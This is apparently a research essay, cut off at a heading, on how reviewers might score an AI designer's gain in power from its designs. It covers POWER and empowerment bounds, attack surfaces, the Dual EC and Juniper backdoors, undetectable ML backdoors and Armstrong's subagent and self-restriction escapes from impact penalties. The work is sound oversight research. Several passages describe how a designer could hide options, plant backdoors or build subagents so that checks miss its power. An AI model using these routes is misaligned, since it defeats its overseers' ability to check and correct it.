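For a single agent, adding actions never lowers the optimal value for any goal, because the agent can ignore the new actions and follow its old plans. POWER averages over goals, so it can't fall either. Neither can empowerment, or capability if the agent makes no mistakes. The argument assumes that the other people involved behave as before. If the company learned that the designer could stop the pump, it might disconnect the designer from everything else, and the extra action would then leave the designer worse off.

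Let L be a level of power calculated from the listed actions, and let u be the amount that the unlisted actions would add, which is zero or more. With d for the built design and b for the baseline, as before,

true score = [L(d) + u(d)] − [L(b) + u(b)] = listed score + u(d) − u(b)

The listed score is too low if the unlisted actions add more in the world with the design, and too high if they add more in the baseline world.

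The table shows how this can affect the open-port controller. It uses independent uniform rewards and a single permanent choice, so POWER is k/(k + 1) when k outcomes are available. The baseline is the sealed controller in every row except the last.

| What the list leaves out | Outcomes without the port | Outcomes with the port | True score in POWER | True score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 3 | 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 | 1.58 |
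| The designer can already stop the pump another way | 2 | 3 | 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12 | 0.58 |
| An unlisted use of the port opens seven outcomes | 1 | 7 | 7/8 − 1/2 = 3/8 | 2.81 |
| Both of these | 2 | 7 | 7/8 − 2/3 = 5/24 | 1.81 |
| The old controller has a flaw that opens seven outcomes, and the new one removes it | 7 | 3 | 3/4 − 7/8 = −1/8 | −1.22 |

The reviewer's list gives a score of 1/4 in every row. With a limit of 0.1, the reviewer would reject the controller in all five cases, even though its true score is about 0.08 in the second and it reduces the designer's options in the last.

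A longer list doesn't necessarily make the score more accurate. Suppose the fourth row is correct, so the true score is about 0.21. The original list gives 0.25, only 0.04 too high, because its two omissions partly cancel out. If the reviewer then discovers the extra uses of the port but not the other way to stop the pump, the score rises to 0.375 and the error grows to 0.17. A reviewer who examines the new design closely but doesn't check the baseline is likely to make this mistake. Searching both worlds equally hard, perhaps with another AI standing in for the designer, should reduce the risk but can't remove it.

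Without any assumptions about the unlisted actions, the reviewer knows only that each level lies between its listed value and 1. The open port's true score could be anywhere from −1/4 to 1/2. If the reviewer can show that the designer keeps every option it had before with the new controller, including the unlisted ones, the score can't be negative, and the range shrinks to between 0 and 1/2. That range is still far too wide to tell whether the score is within a limit of 0.1.

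Comparing two new designs with each other removes part of the problem, because both scores contain u(b) and it cancels. Only the unlisted uses of the two designs can then reverse their order. The worst-case score, which uses the goal with the largest gain, is also less sensitive here. It stays at 1 in the first four rows, because a designer that values only "slow" gains 1 from the port even if it could already stop the pump. In the last row it falls to 0 if the seven outcomes include the three that the new port offers. But it is steady partly because it gives almost every port the same score.

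### Counting the messages that can get in

Some methods avoid listing the designer's future actions by examining the designed object instead. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* describes an agent that builds its own successor. The builder has to approve the successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will sense, think or do, so it can refer to those things only in general statements. For example, an engineer can study a pump's controller to check the general statement "Whatever message arrives, the pump keeps running."

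A port that takes b bits accepts at most 2ᵇ different messages. If everything else stays the same and the controller has no random parts, each message leads to one outcome, so the designer can choose among at most 2ᵇ outcomes. This limit holds whether the designer sends the message itself, tricks an engineer into sending it, or uses a method that nobody has invented yet.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the corresponding limit for repeated use. An agent with a choice of |A| actions at each of T steps has an empowerment of at most

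T × log₂|A|

If the open port takes one of its three commands each day for 30 days, the designer's empowerment is at most 30 × log₂ 3, or about 48 bits. For a single choice with uniform random rewards, the number of commands also limits POWER. A one-bit port can raise POWER by at most 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 over the sealed controller, and a two-bit port can raise it by at most 4/5 − 1/2 = 0.3.

The reviewer has to count a signal's timing as well as its content. Suppose a port accepts only one signal, which stops the pump for good. A designer who can send it on any day of the year, or never, has 366 choices, or about 8.5 bits. A reviewer who looked only at content would count one message and conclude that it carried no information.

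#### Few bits and high stakes

A lot can be at stake even when the number of bits is small. One bit can determine whether a single pump runs, or whether every pump in the town stops during a fire. The number of bits limits how many outcomes the designer can choose among later, but the designer already decided what those outcomes would be when it wrote the controller's code. By contrast, 24 bits might only set the colour of an indicator light, to any of about 17 million colours. Empowerment depends on how many outcomes are available, not how much they matter, which is why the board of useless switches in an earlier example had more than twice the empowerment of the working doors.

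Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that an agent pursuing one of N goals needs at most log₂ N bits of a channel's capacity, however large that capacity is. A designer that cares only about the pump's three conditions therefore needs no more than 1.58 bits. If the reviewer allows ports of up to 10 bits, the limit doesn't constrain this designer.

A simple inequality connects the number of bits with the stakes. Suppose engineers send the port random messages, with every b-bit message equally likely, and find the probability of some bad event, such as a flood. That probability is the average over all 2ᵇ messages, and the average must be at least 1/2ᵇ of the probability for the most dangerous message. So

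chance with the most dangerous message ≤ 2ᵇ × chance with a random message

If random messages to a three-bit port cause a flood once in a million trials, the designer can't raise the chance above eight in a million, whatever its goal and however it sends the message. But at 20 bits the limit is already above 1, so it doesn't help the reviewer, and many useful ports take much longer messages. Establishing a probability of one in a million also takes several million trials.

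These limits cover only the inputs the reviewer has identified. A controller may also respond to its temperature sensor or to small changes in the voltage of its power supply, and an improvised radio like Yudkowsky's would be one more input. The reviewer still needs a list, but one object's inputs are easier to list than everything a designer might do in the next ten years, because the reviewer can put the controller on a bench, shield it and take it apart.

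#### Measuring influence inside a program

Computer scientists have made this kind of count for real software. In *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence* (2009), James Newsome, Stephen McCamant and Dawn Song wanted to reduce false alarms from a common defence against hackers. The defence marks all data from outside, follows it through the program, and raises an alarm if that data helps decide which instruction the program runs next. Many harmless programs trigger the alarm, such as a server that uses part of a request to choose among a few built-in routines.

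The researchers measured how much influence the outside data had by translating the relevant calculation into a logical formula and using an automatic solver to count, or closely estimate, how many different values the outsider could produce. An outsider who can choose among eight routines has 3 bits of influence over the next instruction, while an attacker who can send the program to any address on a 32-bit machine has 32 bits. In tests on network servers with real security flaws, including those that the Blaster and SQL Slammer worms had exploited, the method correctly separated the attacks from the false alarms.

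A reviewer could use the method to measure how much a port can influence the signal to the pump's motor. It worked well for Newsome and his co-authors partly because they measured influence over which instruction a program runs next. An outsider has no legitimate reason to choose that instruction arbitrarily, so more bits of influence mean more danger. More influence over the pump's motor isn't always more dangerous, since the company may want a remote operator to choose the speed freely but never want anyone to stop the pump during a fire. The method also starts from a run of the program, so it could miss a port that needs a secret key and does nothing in that run.

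Clarkson and Schneider separate two kinds of harm to a program's integrity. Contamination is the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs, which is roughly what the bit counts above measure. Suppression is the amount of information that the outputs lose. Suppose the company's command to the pump is equally likely to be "run" or "stop", so it carries 1 bit, and the designer can send a message that forces a stop. If the designer always sends it, its messages never vary and carry no information, so there is no contamination, but the company's 1 bit is lost. A reviewer who measures only the information flowing from the designer to the pump, assuming the designer behaves as expected, would miss this loss.

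### Ways in and unknown flaws

People who defend computer networks can't list future attackers' actions either. One thing they measure instead is the attack surface, the set of points where an outsider could get into a system or get data out of it. According to *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015), Howard and colleagues introduced the idea, and Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing later defined it formally in terms of a system's methods, channels and untrusted data. Their metric gives each of these more weight if an attacker could do more damage through it and less if it takes more effort to reach, and the total is the size of the attack surface.

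For the pump, this gives a sensible first result without a list of the designer's plans, because the open-port controller has a channel that the sealed one lacks. It goes wrong with the keyed port, which counts for less than the open one because most people would find it harder to use. The designer has the key and can use both equally easily, so a reviewer would have to recalculate the effort from the designer's position. The total can also mislead. Unless the damage weights are right, several ports that can only slow the pump for a minute may get a higher total than a single port that can stop it permanently.

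Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) proposed a metric for flaws that nobody has found yet. Defenders call an attack through such a flaw a zero-day attack. *k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) explains that security researchers had considered the risk of unknown flaws unmeasurable because software flaws are so hard to predict. The metric assumes that unknown flaws may exist and counts how many different ones, k, an attacker would need at minimum to reach a particular target, so it doesn't have to predict them. A higher k is safer because an attacker is less likely to have several different flaws that all work on the same network at the same time.

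Suppose that to affect the pump, the designer would need one unknown flaw in the company's firewall, another in its control server and a third in the sealed controller, so the baseline k is 3. The new controller has an open port that accepts messages from the office network, just behind the firewall. This lowers k to 1, so the designer needs two fewer flaws. If the firewall, server and sealed controller all ran the same software, a single flaw might open all three, and k would then be 1 in both worlds.

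How much those two flaws matter depends on how easily the designer finds them. If it has a 10% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, its chance of reaching the pump rises from 0.1% to 10%. If it has a 90% chance of finding each, its chance of reaching the pump rises only from 73% to 90%, because the baseline already gave little protection. A reviewer also shouldn't count flaws in components that the designer wrote, since the designer may have known about them from the start.

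Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues point out in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the exact value of k is intractable to compute, and that the metric assumes a complete attack graph, a map of all the ways an attacker could move through the network. So the reviewer needs a complete list of routes, though no longer a list of flaws. If the map lacks a route, the calculated k can only be too high, just as a level of power calculated from an incomplete list can only be too low. The saving can again be wrong in either direction. An old maintenance line that already lets the designer reach the pump with one flaw would cut the saving from two to zero. An unnoticed wireless receiver in the new controller that required no flaw would raise it from two to three.

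#### Do these metrics predict break-ins?

The evidence is indirect. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* tested a simpler measure than Manadhata and Wing's. It counts code as part of the attack surface if the code appears in a stack trace, which records the chain of routines that were running when a program crashed. In a trial on Windows 8, this selected 48.4% of the binaries (compiled program files), and those contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. The selected binaries therefore averaged about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities as the rest.

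That is useful for deciding where to look first, but finding the flaws remained difficult. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* also used statistical models to predict which binaries are vulnerable. The models found 7% of the vulnerable binaries when they covered the whole system and 10% when they covered only the selected half. In both cases, half of the binaries they flagged were false alarms.

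These figures concern flaws that people had already found. An attacker also cares about what a flaw leads to. Heavily used code may have more known flaws partly because more people examine it. A direct test of k-zero-day safety would calculate k for many networks and record which ones attackers later broke into. No such test seems to exist.

Even good evidence from ordinary software might not apply to a designer that deliberately builds itself a way in. Human programmers introduce most of their flaws by accident, so flaws tend to be common where code is complicated and exposed. A designer that knew the reviewer's metric could build its entry point wherever the metric gave a low score.

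### The economics of unforeseen contingencies

Economists have studied how people prepare for events that they can't describe. In 1992 Kreps reinterpreted his work on menus as a model of such unforeseen contingencies. A person may have no idea what will happen next year and still know that something could change what they want, so they prefer to keep more options open. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini developed this interpretation in 2001 and used the size of the set of possible tastes to measure the person's uncertainty about what may happen.

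The reviewer can use this to value precautions without naming the danger. Suppose the water company can fit a manual shut-off valve. The uses it can list are worth £400 a year, but it would pay up to £1,000. The other £600 is what it thinks the uses it can't list are worth. The company would also prefer the designer to have a shorter menu, much as the dieter prefers a menu without dessert. The discount it would demand before accepting an extra port would show how much that port worries it.

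But in this theory, only the person's future taste is unknown. The items on the menu are known, because Dekel and his co-authors build every menu from lotteries over a fixed set of outcomes. A diner may be unsure whether he will want fish or steak, but he knows the restaurant serves both. The reviewer has the opposite problem, since it can easily assume that the designer will want to stop pumps but doesn't know which options the designer will have.

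The theory also describes the person making the choice, so it can't correct that person's mistakes. Someone who satisfies its conditions behaves as if they had coherent beliefs about a definite set of future tastes, whether or not those beliefs are well founded. The company's extra £600 might reflect sound caution or a bad experience with a different pump. A company that has never imagined an improvised radio will pay nothing to prevent one, just like a company that has considered the possibility and correctly dismissed it.

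## Options that only the designer can see

Without the key, the company's engineers can't tell the keyed-port controller from the sealed one, so they calculate a POWER of 1/2 and an option score of 0. The designer has the key, which raises its POWER to 3/4 and makes the true score 1/4, or 1.58 bits. The two calculations differ only in K, the designer's private knowledge.

POWER doesn't separate the designer from the engineers, because its definition assumes a perfect planner, and one possible plan is to send the right key at the first attempt. The key therefore counts as available to everyone, like the winning lottery ticket, and anyone who can send messages has a POWER of 3/4. To tell the designer and the engineers apart, the reviewer has to consider only plans that each could choose with what they know.

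Reading the controller's code may help more than sending it messages. An engineer who finds a routine that checks for a key knows there is a port, and only has to ask who might hold the key. A cautious reviewer could assume that the designer knows every secret it could easily have recorded while making the design. Under this rule, the reviewer can give the keyed port its full 1/4 without learning the key.

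### Dual EC: a constant with a possible secret

The rule is harder to apply when the lock looks like an ordinary number, as it did in Dual EC. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed this pseudorandom number generator, and the standards agency NIST standardized it in June 2006. It turns a small secret number, its state, into a long stream of numbers that should look random. Encryption software makes keys from the stream, so anyone who can predict it can read the messages.

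Dual EC uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy. Working out which number someone used is infeasible, as far as anyone publicly knows. At each step the generator derives a secret number r from its state. It outputs most of the x-coordinate of rQ and uses the x-coordinate of rP as its next state. Some number e satisfies eQ = P, and anyone who knows e can calculate

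e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP

This gives them the next state and every later output. The generator omits 16 bits from each output, but that leaves them only 65,536 possibilities to check.

In *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, presented at a 2007 conference, Shumow and Ferguson pointed out that whoever chose Q could have started from a secret number and calculated Q from it. The standard did not explain where Q came from. They tested the attack with a constant of their own, and 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state in every experiment. They claimed only that nobody outside could tell whether the designer knew e, and said explicitly that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door.

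#### What a score could have flagged

A reviewer could have scored Dual EC without knowing e or whether anyone had it. A suitable baseline is the same generator with a Q from a public random procedure. The score is positive if the designer kept e, because it can then read messages that it couldn't read under the baseline, and zero otherwise. The cautious rule gives the positive score, because recording e while choosing Q would have been easy. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) write in *Dual EC* that the designer could easily have chosen constants that let it predict all outputs.

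Such a score says nothing about guilt, but it would have identified the constant to replace.

Somebody would also have had to notice the algebra, since a reviewer who missed it would have left prediction off the list of actions and scored Dual EC at zero. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the company Certicom and the NSA both knew of the back door by 2005. Certicom's patent application, which included examples of how to exploit the back door, became public a month after the standard.

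News reports in 2013, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, said the NSA had put the back door there. NIST replied that it would not deliberately weaken a standard, according to the archived Wikipedia article *Dual EC DRBG*. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) reported that the security company RSA had told developers to stop using Dual EC as the default in one of its products. Project Bullrun still says only that Dual EC may have been part of a deliberate attack.

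#### An intruder changes the lock

Juniper Networks, which makes network security equipment, added Dual EC to its ScreenOS software in 2008, using its own Q. In December 2015 it announced that someone had put unauthorised code into ScreenOS. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2016) explains that an intruder who had replaced Q could decrypt customers' private connections just by eavesdropping on them.

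The intruder replaced the constant in 2012 and also changed the stored answers that the software uses to check the generator, so that check would not have revealed the new constant. Checkoway and colleagues add that Juniper never verifiably showed that nobody knew the secret behind its original Q. To confirm the danger, the researchers installed their own constant on a real device and decrypted a single connection without seeing any other traffic.

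*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway et al., 2018), a later version of the paper, compares Dual EC to systems that would give the police a key to encrypted data. In Dual EC, an intruder who replaces Q with a value of their own gets the key. A reviewer who approved a keyed port because it trusted the designer would face the same risk, since someone else could gain the designer's options by changing one number.

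### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Dual EC had a visible constant that people could question, but a designer's secret in a machine-learning model may leave no such trace. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate on the bank's test cases, but the company keeps a backdoor key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

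They prove two results, which differ in what the examiner can see.

| | Examiner can only run the model | Examiner also sees all the weights and the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse) | Certain lattice problems are hard, or a problem called planted clique is |
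| Result | No efficient examiner can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ | No efficient examiner can tell a backdoored model from a clean one |

"Efficient" means that the examiner's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Cryptographers already rely on assumptions like these to protect data. The first result holds even if the examiner has the original model as an exact baseline, but only the second guarantees that a backdoor will go undetected by someone who reads the weights.

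The consequence for an option score follows directly. Let T be any efficient program that reads a model and returns a score, and let t be the reviewer's limit. For the networks in the second result,

P(T > t for a backdoored model) ≈ P(T > t for a clean model)

A test that rejects 90% of backdoored models must also reject about 90% of clean ones. Otherwise, checking whether T exceeds t would be an efficient way to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. The cautious rule still works in a sense, but it gives the same high score to every model from an untrusted trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly conclude that anyone who uses such a model has to accept the risk of a backdoor.

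#### What the key adds

A hidden key matters to an option score only if it lets the designer do something it couldn't do under the baseline. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, measure something close to this. They study pairs of different inputs to which a model gives almost the same output, which could let a dangerous item pass as a harmless one. Their "backdoor strength" is

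smallest gap an efficient outsider can achieve / largest gap left to the key holder

If outsiders can't get two outputs closer than 10 units and the key holder always gets them within 0.1, the strength is 100. Any strength above 1 means the key holder has an ability that outsiders lack.

By this kind of comparison, the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 has a strength below 1, because an outsider can do better without the key than the designer can with it. Since the backdoor is undetectable, the outsider's method must also work on clean models. Otherwise it would be an efficient way to tell backdoored models from clean ones. The designer could therefore have used the method on a clean model, so the backdoor's option score against that baseline may be close to zero.

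The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues describe is much stronger, and its strength grows exponentially with how much the network's first layer compresses the input. It is also harder to detect. If the statistical distance between backdoored and clean models is 0.01, any test, however long it runs, will reject backdoored models at most one percentage point more often than clean ones. Clean models also contain pairs of inputs like those the backdoor exploits, but nobody can find them efficiently. The two kinds of model are therefore nearly identical, and almost the only difference is that the trainer of a backdoored model knows how to find these pairs.

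The result applies to networks with a fixed random first layer, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs. The experiments are preliminary. A trainer can also use the same secret to prove who trained a model, so an honest trainer might have a reason to keep one.

Other recent work extends the 2022 results to networks closer to those in use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the earlier white-box proof needs a single layer and weights from a known random distribution, which trained models don't have. It adds that a method for language models exists but is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims a formal guarantee for modern image networks. In one of its tests, the backdoored model classified altered pictures of ships as trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for the clean model,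 so the backdoor added 60 points. Overall accuracy fell from 94% to 91%, which a reviewer might notice if they had a clean model to compare it with. In a test on blood cells, accuracy stayed at 98% while the attack's success rate rose from 19% to 96%.

### Making the secret useless

A reviewer that can't find a secret may still be able to disable it. The simplest method is to take the choice of constants away from the designer. For Dual EC, NIST could have derived Q from public data by a fixed procedure that anyone could repeat. The standard described such a procedure for users who wanted their own points, but gave no derivation for its default Q. Shumow and Ferguson suggested generating a new random Q for each copy of the generator, so no single secret would work on all of them.

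This works for constants that only have to be random and for locks that the company knows about. If the water company replaces the key to the keyed port, the designer's POWER falls back to 1/2, and the company keeps its remote shut-off. It doesn't help with a port hidden in the controller's ordinary logic, because nobody can replace that logic with random numbers.

Training a model also uses random numbers, and the white-box backdoors of 2022 are planted by tampering only with those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them correctly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. The trainer must also prove that it followed the agreed training method. These proofs take considerably more work than the training itself. They suit a client that only rents computing power and knows exactly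 which method it wants. A client that pays for the trainer's expertise has no agreed method to check against, and neither, usually, does a company that asks an AI for a design.

Another approach is to put a trusted component between the secret and anything it could affect. Juniper claimed in 2013 that ScreenOS did this by passing Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have blocked the known attacks even from someone who knew the secret. But Checkoway and colleagues found that the two parts of the program shared a counter. The first part set it to 32, the value that marked the second part's work as complete, so the raw output went straight to the user. A filter like this suits designs whose output the company can process further, provided that somebody checks that the filter runs.

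Changing a finished model is less reliable. A client might retrain it briefly to try to disrupt any backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can convert any neural network into one that behaves identically and doesn't change under the usual form of retraining. They also analyse smoothing, in which the client runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. This removes the effect of alterations much smaller than the noise. More noise makes the model less accurate, and a designer that knows how much noise the client adds can prepare larger alterations. Smoothing therefore suits tasks in which nearby inputs should get similar answers and someone else would notice a large alteration.

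### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that removes backdoors without looking for them, which it compares to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. It defines a backdoor broadly, as any procedure that picks, with hostile intent, one of the many possible models that are accurate enough for a task. A specification leaves a designer free to make that choice, and the method replaces the designer's pick with a model that barely depends on it.

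The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. For example, a program might add numbers modulo 100 but give wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 48, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for 37 + 60 = 97 and 48 − 60 = 88 (modulo 100). The user then asks for 97 + 88, which gives 85. The user never asks for 37 + 48 directly, so a wrong answer to that sum has no effect. Each attempt relies on three answers, so it fails at most 45% of the time, and the most common result over many attempts is almost certainly right.

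A version for the pump would work if the correct motor speed is close to a weighted sum of the sensor readings:

1. The company picks two random sets of readings that lie on a straight line with the real ones. It picks them so that each set, taken alone, is an ordinary random input.
2. It asks the controller for the speed at each.
3. It extends the line through the two answers to find the speed for the real readings.
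4. It repeats this several times and takes the median.

With one sensor, the real reading might be 20 and the random ones 50 and 80. If the controller gives speeds of 35 and 50 for the random readings, the speed rises by 0.5 per unit of the reading, so the right speed at 20 is 20. A designer that had set the controller to stop the pump at a reading of exactly 20 would achieve nothing, because the controller almost never receives that reading. A key hidden among the readings would fail for the same reason.

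The errors grow with the number of sensors, though the number of questions doesn't. With ten sensors, the basic theorem requires a controller accurate to 0.005% on most inputs to get a final answer within 1%. The designer can also still push the answer anywhere within that 1%. An improved version prevents it from consistently pushing in one direction, if the noise in the correct answers is itself harmless.

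Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for some yes-or-no tasks, including those that a short series of questions can decide. They make assumptions about the task and the distribution of its inputs, but none about the model's honesty. The client can check the model's accuracy on a random sample. It is an open question whether many real tasks have enough structure for the method to work. It wouldn't suit the open port's commands, because the responses to "normal" and "slow" don't determine the right response to "stop".

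Later work shows how unusual it is to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents a removal method for language models, but the defender must first identify the trigger and how the attacker inserts it. *ServeGuard* (2026) cites the undetectability results as a reason to stop relying on detection. It aims instead to confine hidden channels in a way that others can verify, relative to a publicly declared monitor.

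Goldwasser and colleagues show that when a task has no structure, so that knowing the answer to one input doesn't help predict the answer to another, cleaning a model by questioning it takes about as much data as training a new one. In that case, the client might as well start again with a builder it trusts. Starting again could be the cheapest response for a pump controller with a one-line specification, but the client would lose whatever the AI's design did better.

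## Designs that serve the designer without giving it options

Unlike a keyed port or a backdoor, the timed controller has no option to hide from the reviewer. It stops the pump on a set date, whatever anyone does, and an engineer who reads its code can work out everything that will happen. Because it gives the designer no options, its option score is zero, even if the designer wanted the pump to stop.

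### The timed controller's score

Suppose the pump runs normally for the next T steps and then stops for good. If n and o are the rewards that a goal gives to a normal pump and a stopped one, the average reward per step is

(1 − γᵀ) × n + γᵀ × o

The designer has nothing to decide, so its POWER is the average of this expression over random goals. Both n and o average 1/2, so POWER is 1/2 for every stopping date. Empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits because only one course of events is possible. The sealed controller has the same POWER and empowerment, so the timed controller scores zero against it on both measures.

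The zero is an average in which large gains and losses cancel. Once the date has passed, a designer that values only "stop" gets 1 instead of 0, and one that values only "normal" gets 0 instead of 1.

In Kreps's theory, a diner who already knows what to order gains nothing from a longer menu. Similarly, a designer that knows it wants the pump stopped in March loses nothing by building in the stop and leaving out the port that would let it control the pump later. If it could have picked any day of the year, or never, it chose among 366 possibilities while writing the code, but the score counts only the choices that remain after delivery.

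A limit on the score does disadvantage a designer whose plans depend on later events. Suppose it wants the pump to stop if there is a fire in the town that year, which has a 30% chance, and to run normally otherwise. The open port gives it the result it wants every time, the sealed controller 70% of the time, and a timed stop only 30%. But the designer could fit a smoke sensor and a rule that stops the pump during a fire. This would work every time, and the score would still be zero as long as the designer couldn't set off the sensor.

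### Armstrong's subagents

A controller with a sensor and a rule is a simple subagent, a separate system that acts on its own and may pursue its builder's goal. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) showed how an agent can use a subagent to escape the penalty in AUP, Turner's method for limiting side effects.

In his main example, a robot on a grid earns its reward when any robot steps on a blue button. A short corridor to the blue button passes a red button, while a long, winding one stays well away from the red button. The auxiliary goal is to reach the red button, and the robot incurs a penalty if its ability to do so rises above the baseline. The robot starts eight squares from the red button. With an illustrative γ of 0.9, its attainable utility for the auxiliary goal is 0.9⁸, or 0.43, at the start and would be 0.9 on the square beside the red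 button. If the penalty has enough weight, the robot takes the long corridor.

The robot can also assemble a second robot from nearby parts. It builds the body, writes the program, and attaches the legs last. The new robot then walks down the short corridor, past the red button, and presses the blue one. The builder is still eight squares from the red button, so its attainable utility stays at 0.43 and it receives no penalty. The penalty depends on what the builder could do if it pursued the red button, not on what the new robot could do with a different program.

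A design can serve its builder without giving it options only if the builder gives up some control. If the new robot obeyed when the builder shouted "go south!", the builder could have the red button pressed in one turn, and its own attainable utility would jump. Likewise, the pump controller with the open port accepts the designer's commands and scores 1/4, while the timed controller accepts no commands and scores 0.

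A designer loses little by giving up control of a machine that will do what the designer wants anyway. In the toy simulations of *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent had an incentive to avoid creating successors whose goals would change their behavior in ways that mattered to the agent. It was indifferent to goal changes that left a successor's choices the same.

Armstrong's earlier post, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, shows how much power the measure can miss. Alcoves along a corridor contain glowing squares, and a robot that touches one can teleport anywhere from then on. The robot can reach the red button only by teleporting, so the penalty discourages it from approaching the alcoves, and it zigzags down the corridor to stay two moves from the nearest one. If walking would take three turns longer than building a subagent, the robot builds one instead.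 The subagent goes straight to an alcove and teleports to the blue button, while the robot does nothing and incurs no penalty.

#### The results by baseline

Under one-step inaction, the subagent escapes the penalty completely. The builder programs it to stand still for two turns and then do as it likes, so activating it doesn't change the builder's route to the red button. From then on the builder does nothing. Since the penalty compares the builder's action with doing nothing, it is zero whatever the subagent does.

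Inaction throughout is harder to escape, because the baseline never resets. The table gives Armstrong's results.

| What the penalty covers | Does a subagent defeat it under one-step inaction? | Under inaction throughout? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in outcomes | Yes | No |
| Losses of the agent's own abilities | Yes | No |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | Yes | Mostly |

The word "mostly" is there because one restriction survives. If the red button lies in the short corridor, the subagent would have to step on it, so the builder could get the auxiliary reward just by waiting. The builder's attainable utility would rise as soon as it switched the subagent on, and the builder would be penalized. The builder therefore has to avoid being *able* to press the red button easily, while the subagent only has to avoid pressing it.

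Penalties on losses work better because a builder that weakens itself is penalized. In one version, the builder has to give its own legs to the subagent. It avoids a penalty only if it keeps command of the subagent, so that it could still order the subagent onto the red button. Armstrong hadn't expected this half of AUP to keep working.

The option score is meant to catch gains, so it belongs in the bottom row. If the baseline is fixed, such as a human reference design, the score belongs in the right-hand column. If a reviewer instead compares each update with the last approved version, the score is closer to the left-hand column, because once the company has installed an independent controller, the baseline includes whatever that controller does later.

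Looking several steps ahead, as full AUP does, doesn't fully solve the problem. If the calculation assumes that the builder waits, and the builder does wait, the subagent can't behave one way in the imagined future and another in the real one. Armstrong accepts that this keeps some restrictions on the subagent, but they are the ones in the right-hand column, which mostly fail to stop gains in power.

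### Escaping by self-restriction

The second robot is unnecessary. Armstrong observes that the penalty depends on the agent's possible future actions, so an agent can reduce it by ruling some of those actions out. In his grid, a robot that makes itself unable to turn while walking can go straight past the red button, one square away. Because it could not step onto the button, its measured ability never rises.

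A designer can limit its own options in several ways. It can build in the stop and seal the controller, as in the timed design. It can also build a keyed port, give the key to another AI with the same goal, and delete its own copy of the key. This lowers its own score from 1/4 to 0 but makes the pump no safer. At the extreme, it could put a complete copy of itself inside the controller and give up any means of commanding that copy. The copy could then run the pump however it chose for years, while the original's POWER stayed at 1/2.

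#### Turner's replies

Turner accepted that the problem was real. In a comment on the teleporter example, he wrote that an agent can make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its actual power, and he called this the main open challenge in impact measurement. He also pointed out that Armstrong had enlarged the agent's set of actions without saying so, since the robot could now write any program and issue requests to the subagent. Armstrong answered that the robot's ability to manipulate nearby objects included these actions.

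Turner's revised formula penalises gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. This was partly an attempt to remove the motive for building a subagent, since an agent would have little reason to build one that had to keep it from getting better at its own goal. Armstrong replied that the subagent's behaviour could depend on when it was finished. Suppose construction takes N turns. A subagent finished on time holds the builder back for one turn and then pursues the builder's goal, while one finished a turn late pursues that goal at once. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then have the same expected value at every turn, so there is no gain to penalise.

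Turner said he basically agreed that self-restriction was the underlying problem, and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive for it. He conceded that the objection had survived all his other improvements, which suggested it was harder to fix than the others. But he thought this was fairly weak evidence, because people had declared AUP doomed before and the faults had turned out to be fixable. Armstrong hoped AUP could be made to work for superintelligent agents, but expected that it couldn't.

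Using the designer's own goal would solve the timed case, because the controller would score 1 if the reviewer knew that the designer valued only "stop". However, a reviewer who already knew this would have little need for a score.

### Possible repairs

#### Treating the design's behaviour as the designer's choice

The reviewer could treat the controller as only the means by which the designer stops the pump, and measure what the designer could have made the controller do. That would measure the designer's freedom before delivery, which is the same for every design. The designer could have written a sealed controller for any of the three conditions, so its POWER is 3/4 whichever design it submits. Against a sealed human design, all four controllers score 1/4, including the sealed one, so the reviewer can't use these scores to choose between them.

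Alternatively, the reviewer could ask what the finished controller could do if it had other goals. Armstrong objects that a subagent needn't have goals or even a brain. The builder might roll a boulder down the corridor, and it makes no sense to suppose that the boulder decides to turn south, because its momentum carries it straight on. A robot's program determines its path just as firmly. The sealed pump controller contains a switch that could cut off the motor, but the controller's code never uses that switch. If the reviewer ignores the code, every controller can stop the pump, but if the reviewer takes the code as given, the timed controller can do only one thing.

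#### Scoring changes in outcomes

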